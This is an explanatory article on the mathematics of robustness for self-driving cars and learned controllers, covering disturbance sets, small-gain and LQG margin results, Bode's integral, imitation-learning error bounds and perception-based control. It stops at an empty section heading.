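# Mathematical principles of robustness: what is known and what remains unsolved for self-driving cars and learned systems

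## What a claim of robustness says, and why driving is the test case

Robustness is the ability of a system to keep working when conditions differ from the ones its designers planned for. A learned system gets its behaviour from fitting a model to data, not from rules that programmers wrote, so for such a system robustness means continuing to work when conditions differ from those in the training data. Statisticians want an estimate that a few corrupted measurements cannot badly distort. Control engineers want an aircraft to stay level when the wind shifts, and people who build image classifiers want the label to stay the same when the light changes. Each group developed its own mathematics. *Robust Processing and Learning* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2026), an overview for signal-processing engineers, dates robust statistics to Peter Huber's work in the 1960s and robust optimisation to the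 1950s. The modern machine-learning branch, in which engineers train models on deliberately harmful inputs, began in the 2010s.

A self-driving car brings these strands together. It has a braking controller that an engineer can analyse with pencil and paper, and neural networks, functions with millions of adjustable numbers fitted to examples, which nobody can analyse that way. It works on public streets, where nobody can choose the conditions. Unlike most uses of AI, driving also has decades of records on how well humans do the same job.

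### The four parts of a claim

The statement "This car is robust" can be proved or refuted only once the speaker specifies the system, the property it should keep, the disturbance set (the changes to input, data, environment or system that it should tolerate) and a quantifier. The quantifier specifies whether the property should hold for every disturbance in the set, with high probability, or only on average.

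Wang and colleagues give the strictest version of a robustness claim. Some factor $\xi$, such as the weather, determines a cost $h(\xi)$, and $\Xi$ is the set of all values the factor might take. The system is robust only if $h(\xi) \le t$ for all $\xi$ in $\Xi$, where $t$ is the highest cost its users will tolerate. The definition also includes a condition on sensitivity, discussed below.

Take an automatic emergency brake, with numbers invented for the purpose. The car travels at 10 metres per second (36 km/h), its sensors pick up a pedestrian 30 metres ahead, and half a second passes before the brakes bite. If the road allows a deceleration of $a$ metres per second squared, the stopping distance in metres is

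$$h(a) = 5 + \frac{50}{a}.$$

On dry asphalt ($a = 8$) the car stops in about 11 metres, on a wet road ($a = 5$) in 15, and on ice ($a = 1$) in 55. A test team runs 1,000 stops: 700 dry, 290 wet and 10 on ice. The mean stopping distance is 12.8 metres, less than half the available distance, and 99% of the stops succeed. In the ten stops on ice, the car is still moving at about 25 km/h when it reaches the pedestrian. Whether the brake "works" depends entirely on the last two parts of the claim.

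| Disturbance set | Quantifier | Does the brake stop within 30 m? |
|---|---|---|
| Dry, wet and ice, in the tested proportions | On average | Yes (mean 12.8 m) |
| Dry, wet and ice, in the tested proportions | In at least 98% of stops | Yes (99%) |
| Dry, wet and ice, in the tested proportions | In at least 99.9% of stops | No |
| Dry, wet and ice | On every surface | No (55 m on ice) |
| Dry and wet only | On every surface | Yes (15 m at worst) |

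The bottom row shows that a maker can honestly promise a great deal by shrinking the disturbance set. For driverless cars, the shrunken set is called the operational design domain, and it consists of the roads, speeds, weather and hours for which the maker approves the car. If the domain excludes ice, the maker's promise about the brakes holds everywhere inside it. But a trip that begins on a wet road can reach a frozen bridge halfway, which takes the car outside the domain.

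Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, draws the same distinctions for AI agents in general, separating expected performance, performance on all but a small share of tasks, and performance on the worst task. Majumdar sets aside the worst case because adding a single adversarial task to the family can lower the minimum to the performance on that task. This objection is fair for open-ended families of tasks but much weaker for a short list of road surfaces.

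The first three rows also depend on the proportions. If the car moves to a northern city where 30% of January stops happen on ice, the failure rate rises from 1% to 30%, although the brake is unchanged. This is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a system was trained on or, as here, tested on and those it meets in use.

Real streets vary in many more ways than grip. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) uses stop signs as an example. A stop sign may be tilted, half hidden or displayed on an LED panel. Sometimes a driver should ignore it, for instance when it is on a shirt, the side of a bus or an open gate, or upside down in a traffic officer's hand. Each case is rare, but there are very many of them, and people in the field call this the long tail. If a thousand kinds of odd situation each turn up once in 100,000 miles, a car meets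 one of them every 100 miles or so.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has made a small, deliberate change to so that a model gets it wrong. A claim about adversaries has to cover every disturbance in the set, because a person looking for a failure may find one that random noise would trigger only once in a billion tries. Most research keeps the set manageable by limiting the size of the change. Hendrycks and colleagues object that real attackers don't have to respect this limit, since malware, for example, only has to get past the detector and doesn't need to closely resemble harmless software.

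The sensitivity condition of Wang and colleagues rests on the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of change in a function's output to change in its input. In the brake example, going from $a = 8$ to $a = 5$ adds 3.75 metres of stopping distance, a ratio of 1.25, while going from $a = 2$ to $a = 1$ adds 25 metres, a ratio of 25. The steepest point in a range determines the constant for the whole range, so the constant is 2 for $a$ between 5 and 8, and 50 once the range extends down to 1. An engineer who knows the grip to within 0.5 can therefore guarantee the stopping distance to within 1 metre on the first range, but only to within 25 metres on the second.

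The definition also needs the ceiling $t$, because a small Lipschitz constant does not prove safety. A brake that took 40 metres to stop the car on every surface would have a constant of zero but would hit the pedestrian every time.

The disturbances so far have come from outside the system, but in a closed loop the system's own actions also change what it observes next. A car that drifts towards the kerb gets a camera view that a well-centred car never gets. If all the training examples came from well-centred driving, the car has caused its own distribution shift. This feedback can amplify errors. In the 2010 Flash Crash, which Hendrycks and colleagues cite, automated trading programs overreacted to market movements that other such overreactions had helped cause, and about a trillion dollars of stock value vanished within minutes. Feedback can also help the system recover, because it can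 use each new observation to correct its last mistake.

### Why no system is robust to everything

A claim of robustness must restrict the set of disturbances, because without a restriction it is false. Majumdar gives a theorem to this effect in work that mainly asks whether "artificial general intelligence" can be defined independently of circumstances. An agent faces tasks drawn from some distribution, and a perturbation turns each task into another. The agent is robust if, for every perturbation in the set, its performance drops by no more than a fixed amount on at least a share $1 - \delta$ of tasks. The theorem is that the agent is not robust if even one perturbation causes a larger drop on any share of tasks above zero.

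As printed, the proof works only when $\delta = 0$, because it treats any probability below 1 as also below $1 - \delta$. With a tolerance of 1%, the robustness claim still holds if a perturbation ruins half a percent of tasks. Replacing "above zero" with "above $\delta$" makes the statement true, but then it does little more than restate what failing means.

A more direct argument works when the set of perturbations is unrestricted. If the agent fails at even one task, the set includes a perturbation that turns every task into that one. For the brake, this perturbation covers every road with ice. An agent that handled 99% of its tasks then handles none, so the claim of robustness fails under any reasonable tolerance.

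Majumdar also proves a subtler lemma, and this one is sound. It too assumes just one failing task. The new distribution uses the old one with probability $1 - \eta$ and substitutes the failing task with probability $\eta$. No event's probability changes by more than $\eta$, yet the agent now fails at least a share $\eta$ of the time. If the brake's buyers tolerate 2% failures and the tests found 1%, replacing slightly more than one stop in a hundred with an icy one pushes failures above 2%. Majumdar's conclusion that arbitrarily small shifts can destroy such properties is too strong. It holds if the tolerance is zero or the agent is already at its limit. Otherwise the shift must be large enough to use up the spare margin.

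These arguments assume only that a system fails somewhere, and every car on the road does. Because they assume so little, they don't show which tasks fail, how often those tasks come up, or whether they will occur in a given city. They do imply that a claim of robustness cannot be true unless it names a disturbance set. Whether that set includes the disturbances a car will actually meet on the street is an empirical question.

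### Why self-driving cars were late

This gap was publicly visible in the early 2020s, when language models and image generators were improving rapidly while self-driving cars seemed stuck in testing. Alyssa Vance, writing as alyssavance (2022), asked why the results were so different in *Humans are very reliable agents*, a post on LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with AI researchers. Google had started its self-driving project years before AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom, but thirteen years after starting it still had no large-scale service.

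Vance answers that researchers score models on their average performance, whereas driving requires matching humans' worst-case performance. Vance roughly estimates human reliability from US traffic deaths, which occur about once per 100 million miles. If a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, that is one fatal decision in ten billion, or 99.99999999% reliability (the post prints one nine too many). On MNIST, a standard test of reading handwritten digits, the best models reached about 99.9%. Redwood Research, a lab working on worst-case behaviour, had reached 99.997% with a text generator. That failure rate is still about five orders of magnitude higher than the estimate for human drivers, and Vance reckons that each further nine typically takes another unit of engineering effort.

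Vance had encountered the problem while working on an AI system for McDonald's drive-throughs. The company did not let the language model compose any speech. Staff approved every line in advance and coded it by hand.

The replies to alyssavance partly weakened the arithmetic. The commenter gwern pointed out that many of the remaining MNIST errors involve ambiguous or mislabelled digits, so 99.9% accuracy there is close to perfect. Vance replied that this was the point, because the field had built its tests for tasks where 99.9% is as good as perfect, and operating heavy machinery is a different kind of task.

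ArthurB's deeper objection is that drivers make many small decisions per mile, not 100 life-or-death ones, and a later decision can usually repair an earlier mistake. If a death took three wrong decisions in a row, and the mistakes were independent, a driver who got one decision in 2,000 wrong would roughly match the human record. That is 99.95% accuracy, which classifiers can reach. But independence is a generous assumption for a learned system. A network that fails to recognise an overturned truck in one camera frame will probably fail in the next frame too, so it may not get the extra reliability that humans gain from second chances.

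Ivan Vendrov argued that Vance was comparing two different skills, because people avoid catastrophe mostly by acting cautiously when something looks strange. He suggested that a digit classifier might also reach six or seven nines if it could answer "I don't know" to the most confusing 0.2% of images. Another commenter doubted that anyone could get a network to give that answer meaningfully on harder tasks. Wang and colleagues use driving in fog to distinguish two strategies. An adaptive driver gauges the visibility and adjusts the fog lights, while a robust driver, in their narrower sense of the word, keeps to a low speed however thick the fog is. Vendrov's cautious human is adaptive, and so must first notice that something is strange. Driving slowly everywhere would remove that requirement, but few passengers would pay for a car that did so.

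Two more replies concern where human drivers' nines of reliability come from. Bucky observed that tasks people could not do reliably would not exist in their present form, and RedMan gave part of the credit to a century of road and vehicle engineering. Both seem right. The "system" behind the human record, in the sense used above, includes the road, the signs and the crumple zones as well as the driver. A driverless car benefits from most of these features too, but their designers had human mistakes in mind.

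People gave other explanations at the time. One was that a chatbot user who gets nonsense can ask again, while a car's error can kill a pedestrian. Scientific American's *We Need Smarter Driverless Vehicle Regulations* draws this contrast and adds that the danger extends to everyone else on the road. Another was that testing is harder, because developers cannot simply try out an unproven car on public roads, and rare failures take enormous mileage to measure. A fleet with the same death rate as Vance's estimate for the average human driver would still have a 5% chance of driving 300 million miles without killing anyone. Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* cites a 2016 paper on this difficulty that argues for measures beyond side-by-side comparison. People also blamed regulation and the limits of a computer that has to fit in a car, run on its battery and respond within a fraction of a second.

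Most of these explanations are part of Vance's. The tolerated share of failures is so small because errors do so much harm, testing is difficult because so small a share is hard to measure, and regulators were largely responding to both. Hardware is the main competing explanation. If larger models handle rare situations better, then cars lagged partly because their makers could not simply build bigger models, as the language-model companies did. Vance's argument cannot rule this out, since it explains only why the required reliability was high, not why learned systems fell short of it.

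Driverless taxis arrived late, but they now carry passengers in many US cities. Their crash records compare well with those of human drivers, though nobody derived those records from a theorem. Service expanded gradually, within operational design domains that the makers chose. The questions now are why the cars work where they do and how, if at all, an engineer could have predicted where they would fail.

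## Proofs about feedback loops, with fixed and with learned controllers

Control engineers have been proving theorems about feedback since the 1930s, and for some feedback loops they can calculate exactly how much error the loop tolerates. The calculation is harder for a driverless car whose controller is a neural network trained to imitate a driver, and harder still when the measurements come from a camera.

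### The small-gain theorem

A hypothetical car steers itself along a lane. A camera and a neural network estimate how far the car is from the lane's centre, a controller turns the wheel based on that estimate, the car moves, and the camera takes its next picture from the new position. We assume that the loop would be stable with perfect position measurements, meaning that a bounded push would cause only a bounded deviation.

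The gain of a component is the largest ratio of its output's peak value to its input's peak value. If the network's estimate of the car's position is off by up to 10 cm, the controller steers the car at most 15 cm off course, so the car and controller together have a gain $g_1 = 1.5$. The network is accurate in the middle of the lane, where its training pictures were taken, but its error grows by up to 4 cm for every 10 cm that the car strays, so its gain is $g_2 = 0.4$.

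Now a crosswind arrives that would push the car $W = 20$ cm off centre even with perfect measurements. Let $X$ be the peak deviation that actually occurs. The network's error is at most $g_2 X$, and this error moves the car by at most another $g_1 g_2 X$, so

$$X \le W + g_1 g_2 X, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad X \le \frac{W}{1 - g_1 g_2}.$$

The product of the gains is 0.6, and the car strays at most 50 cm. Each trip round the loop adds less to the deviation than the last (20 cm, then 12, then 7.2), and the full series sums to 50 cm. If the network's gain were 0.7, the product would be 1.05. Each trip could then add more than the last, and the argument would give no bound.

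This derivation has a gap, because subtracting $g_1 g_2 X$ from both sides is valid only if $X$ is finite, which is what the proof is supposed to establish. We can fix this by applying the inequality to only the first $t$ seconds, when the deviation is certainly finite, and then noting that the resulting bound is the same for every $t$.

Zames (1966), in *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems Part one*, proved the general version, that the closed loop is bounded if the gain around the open loop is less than one. His proof does not require the components to be linear or to stay the same over time. This is useful for a car with a neural network in its control loop, because neural networks are highly nonlinear.

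The small-gain theorem uses only the sizes of signals and ignores their direction. Suppose the network always reads a 30 cm offset as 20 cm. The steering is then too gentle but still points the right way, and the car comes back to the centre. The theorem treats this error the same as one that steers the car towards the kerb. A loop can therefore violate the small-gain condition and still be stable. Zames also proved a result that takes direction into account, for loops made of "positive" components, whose outputs on the whole point in the same direction as their inputs.

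*The Necessity of the Small-Gain Theorem for Time-Varying and Nonlinear Systems* proves that a modified version of the small-gain condition is necessary as well as sufficient when a claim of stability has to cover a whole class of time-varying or nonlinear perturbations. If an engineer knows only the size of the network's error, a condition that ignores the error's direction is little stricter than it needs to be, because some error of that size will act in the wrong direction.

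### Margins, and how an optimal design lost them

Engineers usually describe how close a loop is to instability by two numbers. One is the gain margin, the factor by which the loop's response can grow, or shrink, before it goes unstable. Suppose a simplified car measures its offset at regular intervals and steers to remove half of it each time. If the steering is really $m$ times as strong as the designer thought, each correction multiplies the offset by $1 - m/2$. The offset shrinks as long as $m$ is below 4, so the gain margin is 4. If each measurement arrives one interval late, the limit drops to 2.

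A loop also has a margin for delay, called the phase margin. It is the extra lag, expressed as an angle, that the loop tolerates at the frequency where its amplification is exactly 1. A margin of 60 degrees is a sixth of a cycle, so if that frequency is one cycle every three seconds, the loop tolerates an extra half-second of delay.

By the 1970s, engineers had a design method with excellent margins built in. The linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) applies to a system whose state $x$, for instance the car's offset and heading, follows the linear equation $\dot{x} = Ax + Bu$, where $u$ is the steering command. The designer puts a price $Q$ on deviations and a price $R$ on steering effort, and computes the feedback rule $u = -Lx$ that minimises the total

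$$\int_0^\infty \left(x^\top Q x + u^\top R u\right) dt.$$

A feedback loop with a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) stays stable if its gain is multiplied by any factor greater than one half, and it has a phase margin of at least 60 degrees. The course text *Guaranteed gain and phase margins for LQR* explains that these margins hold for any linear system and any state and control weights that satisfy the standard conditions.

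But LQR needs to know the whole state, and real sensors measure only part of it, with noise. The textbook remedy was to add a Kalman filter, which computes the best estimate of the state from past measurements and commands, and to feed that estimate to the regulator. Together they form the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller, which is optimal on average for normally distributed noise. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that this combination has no guaranteed margins.

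The proof is one small counterexample. Doyle took a system with two state variables and one sensor, and set up a design in which a single number $f$ measures how strongly the regulator reacts and another number $d$ how strongly the filter does. He then let the actuator be $m$ times as strong as the model says. The filter predicts the system's motion from the commands, and it computes this prediction as if $m$ were 1. A linear system is stable only if all the coefficients of a certain polynomial are positive, and in Doyle's example the constant coefficient is

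$$1 + (1 - m)\,df.$$

One coefficient turns negative when $m$ exceeds $1 + 1/(df)$. With the design's weights for deviation and for noise both set to 1, $df$ is about 18 and the loop fails if the actuator is 5.6% too strong. With both weights at 60 the limit is 1%, and at 9,600 it is 0.01%. A second coefficient sets a similar limit on actuators that are too weak. Reducing the penalty on control effort and assuming more noise can make the tolerance arbitrarily small, though engineers of the time regarded both as ways to make a loop less sensitive.

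Many LQG controllers have good margins, but Doyle pointed out that the method doesn't guarantee them, even for systems that are stable without any control, so designers have to check each design separately. As a fix, he suggested designing the filter as if the system had some extra noise. LQG still remained in use for a long time. Bernhardsson and Åström, in *Control System Design*, list its use in the space programme and in aircraft design, where they note that good models are often available. An engineer who knows the actuator's strength to within a hundredth of a percent can accept a very thin margin.

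Control theorists responded over the next few years by changing the problem. LQG minimises an average over random noise. H-infinity control minimises the worst case. If $w$ stands for all the disturbances acting on the loop and $z$ for all the errors the designer cares about, the H-infinity problem is to find the stabilising controller $K$ that achieves

$$\min_K \; \sup_{w \neq 0} \; \frac{\|z\|}{\|w\|},$$

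where $\|\cdot\|$ measures the energy of a signal, the square root of its squared size added up over time. This ratio is a gain, which is why the small-gain theorem applies to it directly. The designer treats the difference between the model and the real car as one more component in the loop. If the rest of the loop has a gain of 2 as seen from that component, the car is stable for every model error with a gain below 0.5. So the controller that minimises the gain also tolerates the largest model error. The designer still has to know that the real error is below 0.5.

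### What no controller can avoid

Hendrik Bode, an engineer at Bell Labs, had already found a limit that applies to every linear controller, H-infinity designs included. Let $|S(\omega)|$ be the factor by which feedback multiplies a disturbance of frequency $\omega$. A value of 0.1 means that the loop suppresses the disturbance tenfold, and a value above 1 means that the loop makes it worse. Bode's integral, in its modern form, is

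$$\int_0^\infty \ln |S(\omega)| \, d\omega = \pi \sum_k \mathrm{Re}(p_k).$$

The $p_k$ are the growth rates of any instabilities in the open loop. The formula holds if the loop is linear and does not change over time, if it is stable once closed, and if its amplification falls off at high frequency at least as fast as $1/\omega^2$, as it does in practically any physical system. When the open loop has no instabilities, the right-hand side is zero, so any suppression at some frequencies is balanced by amplification at others.

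Suppose a steering controller suppresses slow disturbances, such as a steady crosswind or the slope of the road, tenfold over a band 1 rad/s wide (up to about one cycle every six seconds). On a plot of the logarithm of amplification against frequency, this suppression has an area of $\ln 10$, about 2.3, which amplification at other frequencies must balance. If the controller can spread that area evenly over a further 10 rad/s, it amplifies disturbances there by $e^{0.23}$, or about 1.26, which passengers might not notice. If it can use only 2 rad/s, the amplification is $e^{1.15}$, about 3.2.

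The designer can seldom choose the available width. Above some frequency the steering motor can't keep up and nobody knows precisely how the tyres respond, so the loop has to be weak there, and a weak loop leaves disturbances almost unchanged. Instability increases the amplification further. A car that reverses a 3-metre trailer at walking pace, 1.5 metres per second, has to correct an angle that grows at a rate of 0.5 per second, which adds $0.5\pi$, or 1.57, to the area. Over the same 2 rad/s, the amplification rises from 3.2 to 6.9. Doyle later made trade-offs of this kind the core of a wider theory of systems that are robust to some changes and fragile to others.

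Bode's result is unusual among robustness theorems because better engineering cannot get around it when its conditions hold. Nonlinear controllers, adaptive controllers and neural networks fall outside those conditions. A network may still face the same trade-off, but Bode's integral can no longer be used to calculate its size.

### Controllers that learn by watching

In the results so far, an engineer wrote the controller by hand. In imitation learning, the engineer instead records an expert, such as a careful human driver, and fits a network that maps each situation to the action the expert took. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, is ordinary supervised learning on those recordings. The network's small errors can then cause a distribution shift by leading to situations the recordings rarely cover, as with the car that drifted towards the kerb.

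Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell put a number on this in 2010. Suppose the network picks a wrong action with probability $e$ per step in the situations that the expert visits, and that every bad step costs 1. In the worst case one mistake takes the car into unfamiliar territory for the rest of the trip. A first mistake at step $t$ of a trip of $T$ steps then costs up to $T - t + 1$, and adding up over all the steps gives

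$$e\,(T + (T-1) + \dots + 1) \approx \tfrac{1}{2} e T^2.$$

At ten decisions a second, $e = 10^{-6}$ means one wrong action every 28 hours on average, and $T = 1{,}000$ is a drive of 100 seconds. If the car recovered from each mistake at once, it would average 0.001 bad steps per drive. In the worst case it averages about 0.5, because one drive in a thousand goes wrong and stays wrong for an average of 500 steps. Order $eT^2$ is the best bound available without further assumptions. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need*, cite a three-state example from Ross and Bagnell that matches it.

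The $eT^2$ bound assumes that mistakes are permanent. DAgger, which Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011, lets the network drive while the expert labels each situation with the action they would have taken. Its error is of order $\mu e T$, where $\mu$ is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total error if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Drifting 20 cm in a wide lane has a small $\mu$. Pulling out in front of a lorry has a very large $\mu$, and in that case DAgger's bound is no better than $eT^2$. ArthurB also objected to the assumption of permanent mistakes in the reliability arithmetic on LessWrong, and $\mu$ measures how much the chance to recover matters.

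Foster and his co-authors then showed that plain behaviour cloning can do far better than its reputation. They fit the network by minimising the log loss, the standard training objective of language models, which penalises the network by the logarithm of the inverse of the probability it gave to the expert's action. If the expert's choices are deterministic, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the learner's expected total reward falls short of the expert's by at most

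$$8R\,\frac{\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of recorded trips, $R$ is the most reward a trip can bring, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of different policies (rules for choosing actions) that the network could represent. The number of steps does not appear. If each step can earn up to 1, then $R = T$ and the shortfall grows in proportion to $T$, where the older analysis had $T^2$.

The proof works because it measures disagreement over whole trips instead of single steps. The probability that expert and learner disagree at least once during a trip is the same whichever of them is driving, because both would drive identically until the first disagreement. The analysis therefore doesn't depend on what happens in unfamiliar territory. It counts the full value $R$ as lost on any trip with a disagreement, and shows that the share of such trips falls as $1/n$, however long the trips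 are. Ross and Bagnell's bound still holds for a given $e$; the difference is in how small $e$ becomes after training.

The bound applies only if the network can represent the expert's own policy and uses the same parameters at every step. The expert also has to be consistent. If it acts partly at random and each step earns reward, the number of trips needed can grow with $T^2$. A bound without $T$ can still be large. A network with a million 8-bit parameters can represent up to $2^{8{,}000{,}000}$ policies, so the formula guarantees something better than total failure only after about 44 million recorded trips. Trained networks tend to do much better than this kind of counting suggests, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will.

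### Why steering angles are harder than words

For a car, the most important condition in Foster and colleagues' bound is that the learner must match the expert's action *exactly* most of the time. This is reasonable when the action is a chess move or a word, but a steering angle is a real number, so a network that outputs 2.31 degrees where the driver chose 2.30 has disagreed. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a simple case in which a learner approximates a smooth function from $n$ noiseless samples. The learner's typical error shrinks like $1/n$, yet in the worst case the probability that it misses the exact value remains 1. Every trip then contains a disagreement by Foster and colleagues' measure, so their bound guarantees nothing.

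One might hope that tiny disagreements do only tiny harm in a stable system, where the effects of any push die away exponentially. Simchowitz and his co-authors prove that this hope fails. They construct a family of problems in which the system is stable by itself, it is stable under the expert's control, and both system and expert are smooth and deterministic. From $n$ demonstrations, a learner can match the expert on the demonstrated states with an error of order $\epsilon_n$, which shrinks as $n$ grows. But whatever algorithm produces the learner's policy, if the policy is smooth and its randomness does not depend on the state, then on some problem in the family its error in use is at least of order

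$$\min\left\{1.05^{T} \epsilon_n,\; \frac{1}{M L^2}\right\},$$

where $L$ and $M$ measure how steep and how sharply curved the policy is.

The core of the construction needs only two dimensions. The demonstrations vary along one coordinate and never show an error in the other, which can represent a sideways error. There are two possible systems, and the recordings of the expert look the same in both. With one setting of the construction's parameter, a learner that copies the expert on the demonstrated coordinate and responds to a sideways error with strength $a$ will multiply that error at each step by $1.2 + a$ in the first system and by $-0.95 + a$ in the second. The right response is $a = -1.2$ in the first system and $a = 0.95$ in the second, but either one more than doubles the error at each step if used in the other system. The best compromise is $a = -0.125$, which still lets the error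 grow by 7.5% per step in both.

Both systems are stable when left alone, so doing nothing would be safe. In the first system, interaction with the demonstrated coordinate keeps the sideways error in check, but the expert's actions cancel that interaction. A learner that copies the expert faithfully therefore removes the stabilizing interaction without knowing how the expert would have replaced it.

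Starting from an error of one millionth and ignoring constant factors, the growth laws compare as follows.

| Steps (time at ten decisions per second) | $eT$ | $eT^2$ | $e \cdot 1.05^T$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (10 seconds) | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.00013 |
| 300 (30 seconds) | 0.0003 | 0.09 | 2.3, or the ceiling |
| 1,000 (100 seconds) | 0.001 | 1 | the ceiling |

For the first ten seconds, the exponential law gives a smaller error than the quadratic one, so a short test would not reveal the exponential growth. A good score on held-out recordings would not reveal it either. When Simchowitz and his co-authors trained networks on their hard system, the networks' error in use rose during training while their validation error fell. Random commands eventually did better than every learned policy because they do not disrupt the system's own stability.

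The theorem gives a worst case over a family constructed to be difficult, and its conditions suggest several ways to avoid the problem. If the learner knows the system's dynamics, it can avoid the problem, at least in principle, by restricting itself to policies that keep the system stable. A policy that isn't a fixed smooth rule can also avoid it. Suppose a single error $x$ becomes either $\rho x + u$ or $-\rho x + u$ at the next step, where $\rho$ is above 1, $u$ is the control and the learner does not know the sign. Any fixed rule $u = kx$ makes the error grow in one of the two cases. A rule that alternates between $u = -\rho x$ and $u = \rho x$ brings the error to zero within two steps, because one of the two commands cancels it. A controller that infers the sign from the effect of its last command can do the same, and is adaptive in Wang and colleagues' sense.

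This may explain why many robotics engineers have the network commit to a short sequence of actions before it looks again (action chunking), or generate actions with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an action step by step. Engineers had usually justified these methods by the variety of human demonstrations, but on the hard system, where the expert is perfectly uniform, diffusion still beat plain cloning and chunking avoided the exponential growth. No such method is certain to work if the system itself is unstable. For that case, Simchowitz and his co-authors prove growth of $2^T$ for every possible learner, provided the system has enough dimensions for the length of the trip. A car with its wheel held straight lies between these cases, since a small error in heading carries it steadily, but not exponentially, further from the lane's centre.

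Better data helps more reliably. If the demonstrations cover a neighbourhood of the expert's usual path, and the expert steers back from small deviations, then even with plain cloning, the error in operation is larger than the error on the demonstrations by at most a factor proportional to $T$. Such data could come from recording a driver while a computer adds small random nudges to the steering wheel. The recording would then include the driver's corrections, which were missing from the two-system example.

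There is also encouraging experimental evidence. Foster and colleagues cloned an expert that controls a simulated two-legged walker, a task with continuous actions, and found that the shortfall in normalised reward did not depend on the number of steps. So a cloned controller's error does not usually grow exponentially. But an engineer can't tell from recordings alone whether it will in a particular system.

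### A camera in the loop

The lane-keeping example at the start assumed that the network's error grows by at most 4 cm for every 10 cm of deviation. In *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019) worked out the conditions under which such an assumption yields a proof. In their setup, the vehicle has known linear dynamics and only the perception is learned. A network estimates the vehicle's position from each camera image, and the controller treats the estimate as a noisy sensor reading.

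Their proof joins two statements that lean on each other. The first is that closeness to the training data keeps perception accurate: if the network's error is at most $R_0$ at the training points and rises with a slope of at most $S$ within a radius $r$ of them, then at a distance $X$ the error is at most $R_0 + SX$. The other is that accurate perception keeps the vehicle close: its distance from the training data is at most $D + gE$, where $D$ is the distance it would reach with perfect perception, $E$ is the largest perception error and $g$ is the gain from that error to the vehicle's position. Substituting one into the other gives

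$$X \le \frac{D + gR_0}{1 - gS}, \qquad E \le \frac{SD + R_0}{1 - gS},$$

provided that $gS$ is below 1 and the bound on $X$ is no larger than $r$. (The theorem as printed has $D$ in place of $SD$ in the bound on the error, which looks like a slip, since the proof's own steps lead to $SD$.) This is the small-gain theorem with training data in it. The radius is the new element, because outside it nobody has any idea what the network does.

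With the earlier numbers, $g = 1.5$, $S = 0.4$ and $D = 20$ cm, plus an error of $R_0 = 5$ cm at the training points, the car stays within 69 cm of the training data. The proof works if the slope of 0.4 holds out to a metre, but fails if it holds only out to 60 cm. In the second case, the engineer has to collect more pictures or design a controller that reacts less to its measurements, which also tracks its route less tightly.

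Robust control is often considered too cautious, so Dean and her co-authors checked whether a more precise argument could relax the condition. For one class of systems it cannot, because whenever $g$ is at least $1/S$, some perception error with slope $S$ makes the loop unstable. Their example is a double integrator, a standard simplified vehicle model in which the command changes the velocity and the velocity changes the position.

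They also tested the method in CARLA, a driving simulator, using $800 \times 600$ dashboard images and a vehicle that moves as a double integrator around a fixed track. One perception system was a small neural network with about 30,000 training images, and another matched each image against about 200 stored pictures with known positions. Over 200 runs, the controllers designed with the extra condition kept the vehicle close to the training data. Standard controllers, including LQG, treated the perception error as ordinary noise, let the vehicle drift away from the data and could no longer locate it. The robust controller kept the vehicle safe even with the picture-matching system, which may not have satisfied the smoothness assumption. These results are encouraging, but they cover only one vehicle on one route.

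The main analysis assumes that the image depends only on the vehicle's state, so the same position always produces the same picture. This is true in such a simulation but not on a street, where the picture also changes with the sun, the rain and parked cars. Dean and her co-authors say that many of their results extend to noise that has a bounded effect on the network's output, such as random pixel noise or small obstructions. Later work has extended the programme. *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception* (2022) builds on barrier functions, which mark out a safe region and restrict the controller to commands that keep the vehicle inside it despite uncertainty about its state. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) belongs to a line of work on "perception contracts", explicit bounds on a learned perception module's errors.

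### The missing error bound

To use any of these guarantees, an engineer has to supply a bound on the model's error. H-infinity design needs a bound on the gain of that error, and the camera result needs $R_0$, $S$ and $r$. Aircraft makers can measure much of what they need in wind tunnels and test flights.

For a car, even the mechanical part is difficult. Formentin, in *Autonomous road vehicles*, notes that the forces between tyre and road are highly nonlinear and that affordable sensors can't measure them. Cars with stability control and anti-lock brakes have coped because a human driver closes an outer loop around the electronics by noticing a slide and steering differently. Formentin expects the loss of that loop to matter little in ordinary city and motorway driving, where the tyres hardly slip sideways, but a great deal when the car has to swerve round an obstacle. Engineers can still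 bound a road's grip between that of ice and that of dry asphalt, and a guarantee for the whole range is possible if the car always drives as though it were on ice.

Perception errors have no such known bounds. If snow hides the lane markings and the network takes a tyre track for the edge of the lane, its error may be a metre even when the car is centred. With $R_0 = 100$ cm and a radius of one metre, the proof works only if the controller's gain is below 0.57, and the gain in the example is 1.5. In another scene the error could be larger still. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop held for the US National Science Foundation, describes the same difficulty for control systems in general. Designers who used to prove that a system stays inside a known safe set now also have to certify learned vision systems, which are hard to verify formally, and prepare for events that the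 set does not account for.

The bound can instead be estimated from data. Dean and her co-authors do this for $S$ by sampling densely around each training point and taking the steepest slope they find, plus a margin. The margin depends on another smoothness constant that they have to assume, and the number of samples rises exponentially with the number of state variables. They acknowledge that the proof requires the largest error, and that resampling the data, a common way to gauge uncertainty, does not reliably estimate a maximum. Using weaker measures of rare, severe errors, guaranteeing 99.999% reliability would take billions of samples, all from the conditions in which the car will drive.

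## Proofs about corrupted data and changed conditions

To prove anything about a camera in a feedback loop, an engineer needs a bound on the perception error in the conditions where the car will drive. A company usually has plenty of data, but from somewhere else. Suppose it trains a pedestrian detector on labelled images from Phoenix, where it almost never snows, and then wants to use the detector in Minneapolis in January. Statisticians and learning theorists have proved several kinds of guarantee that might help, but each requires the company to know something beforehand.

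### One bad reading in a hundred

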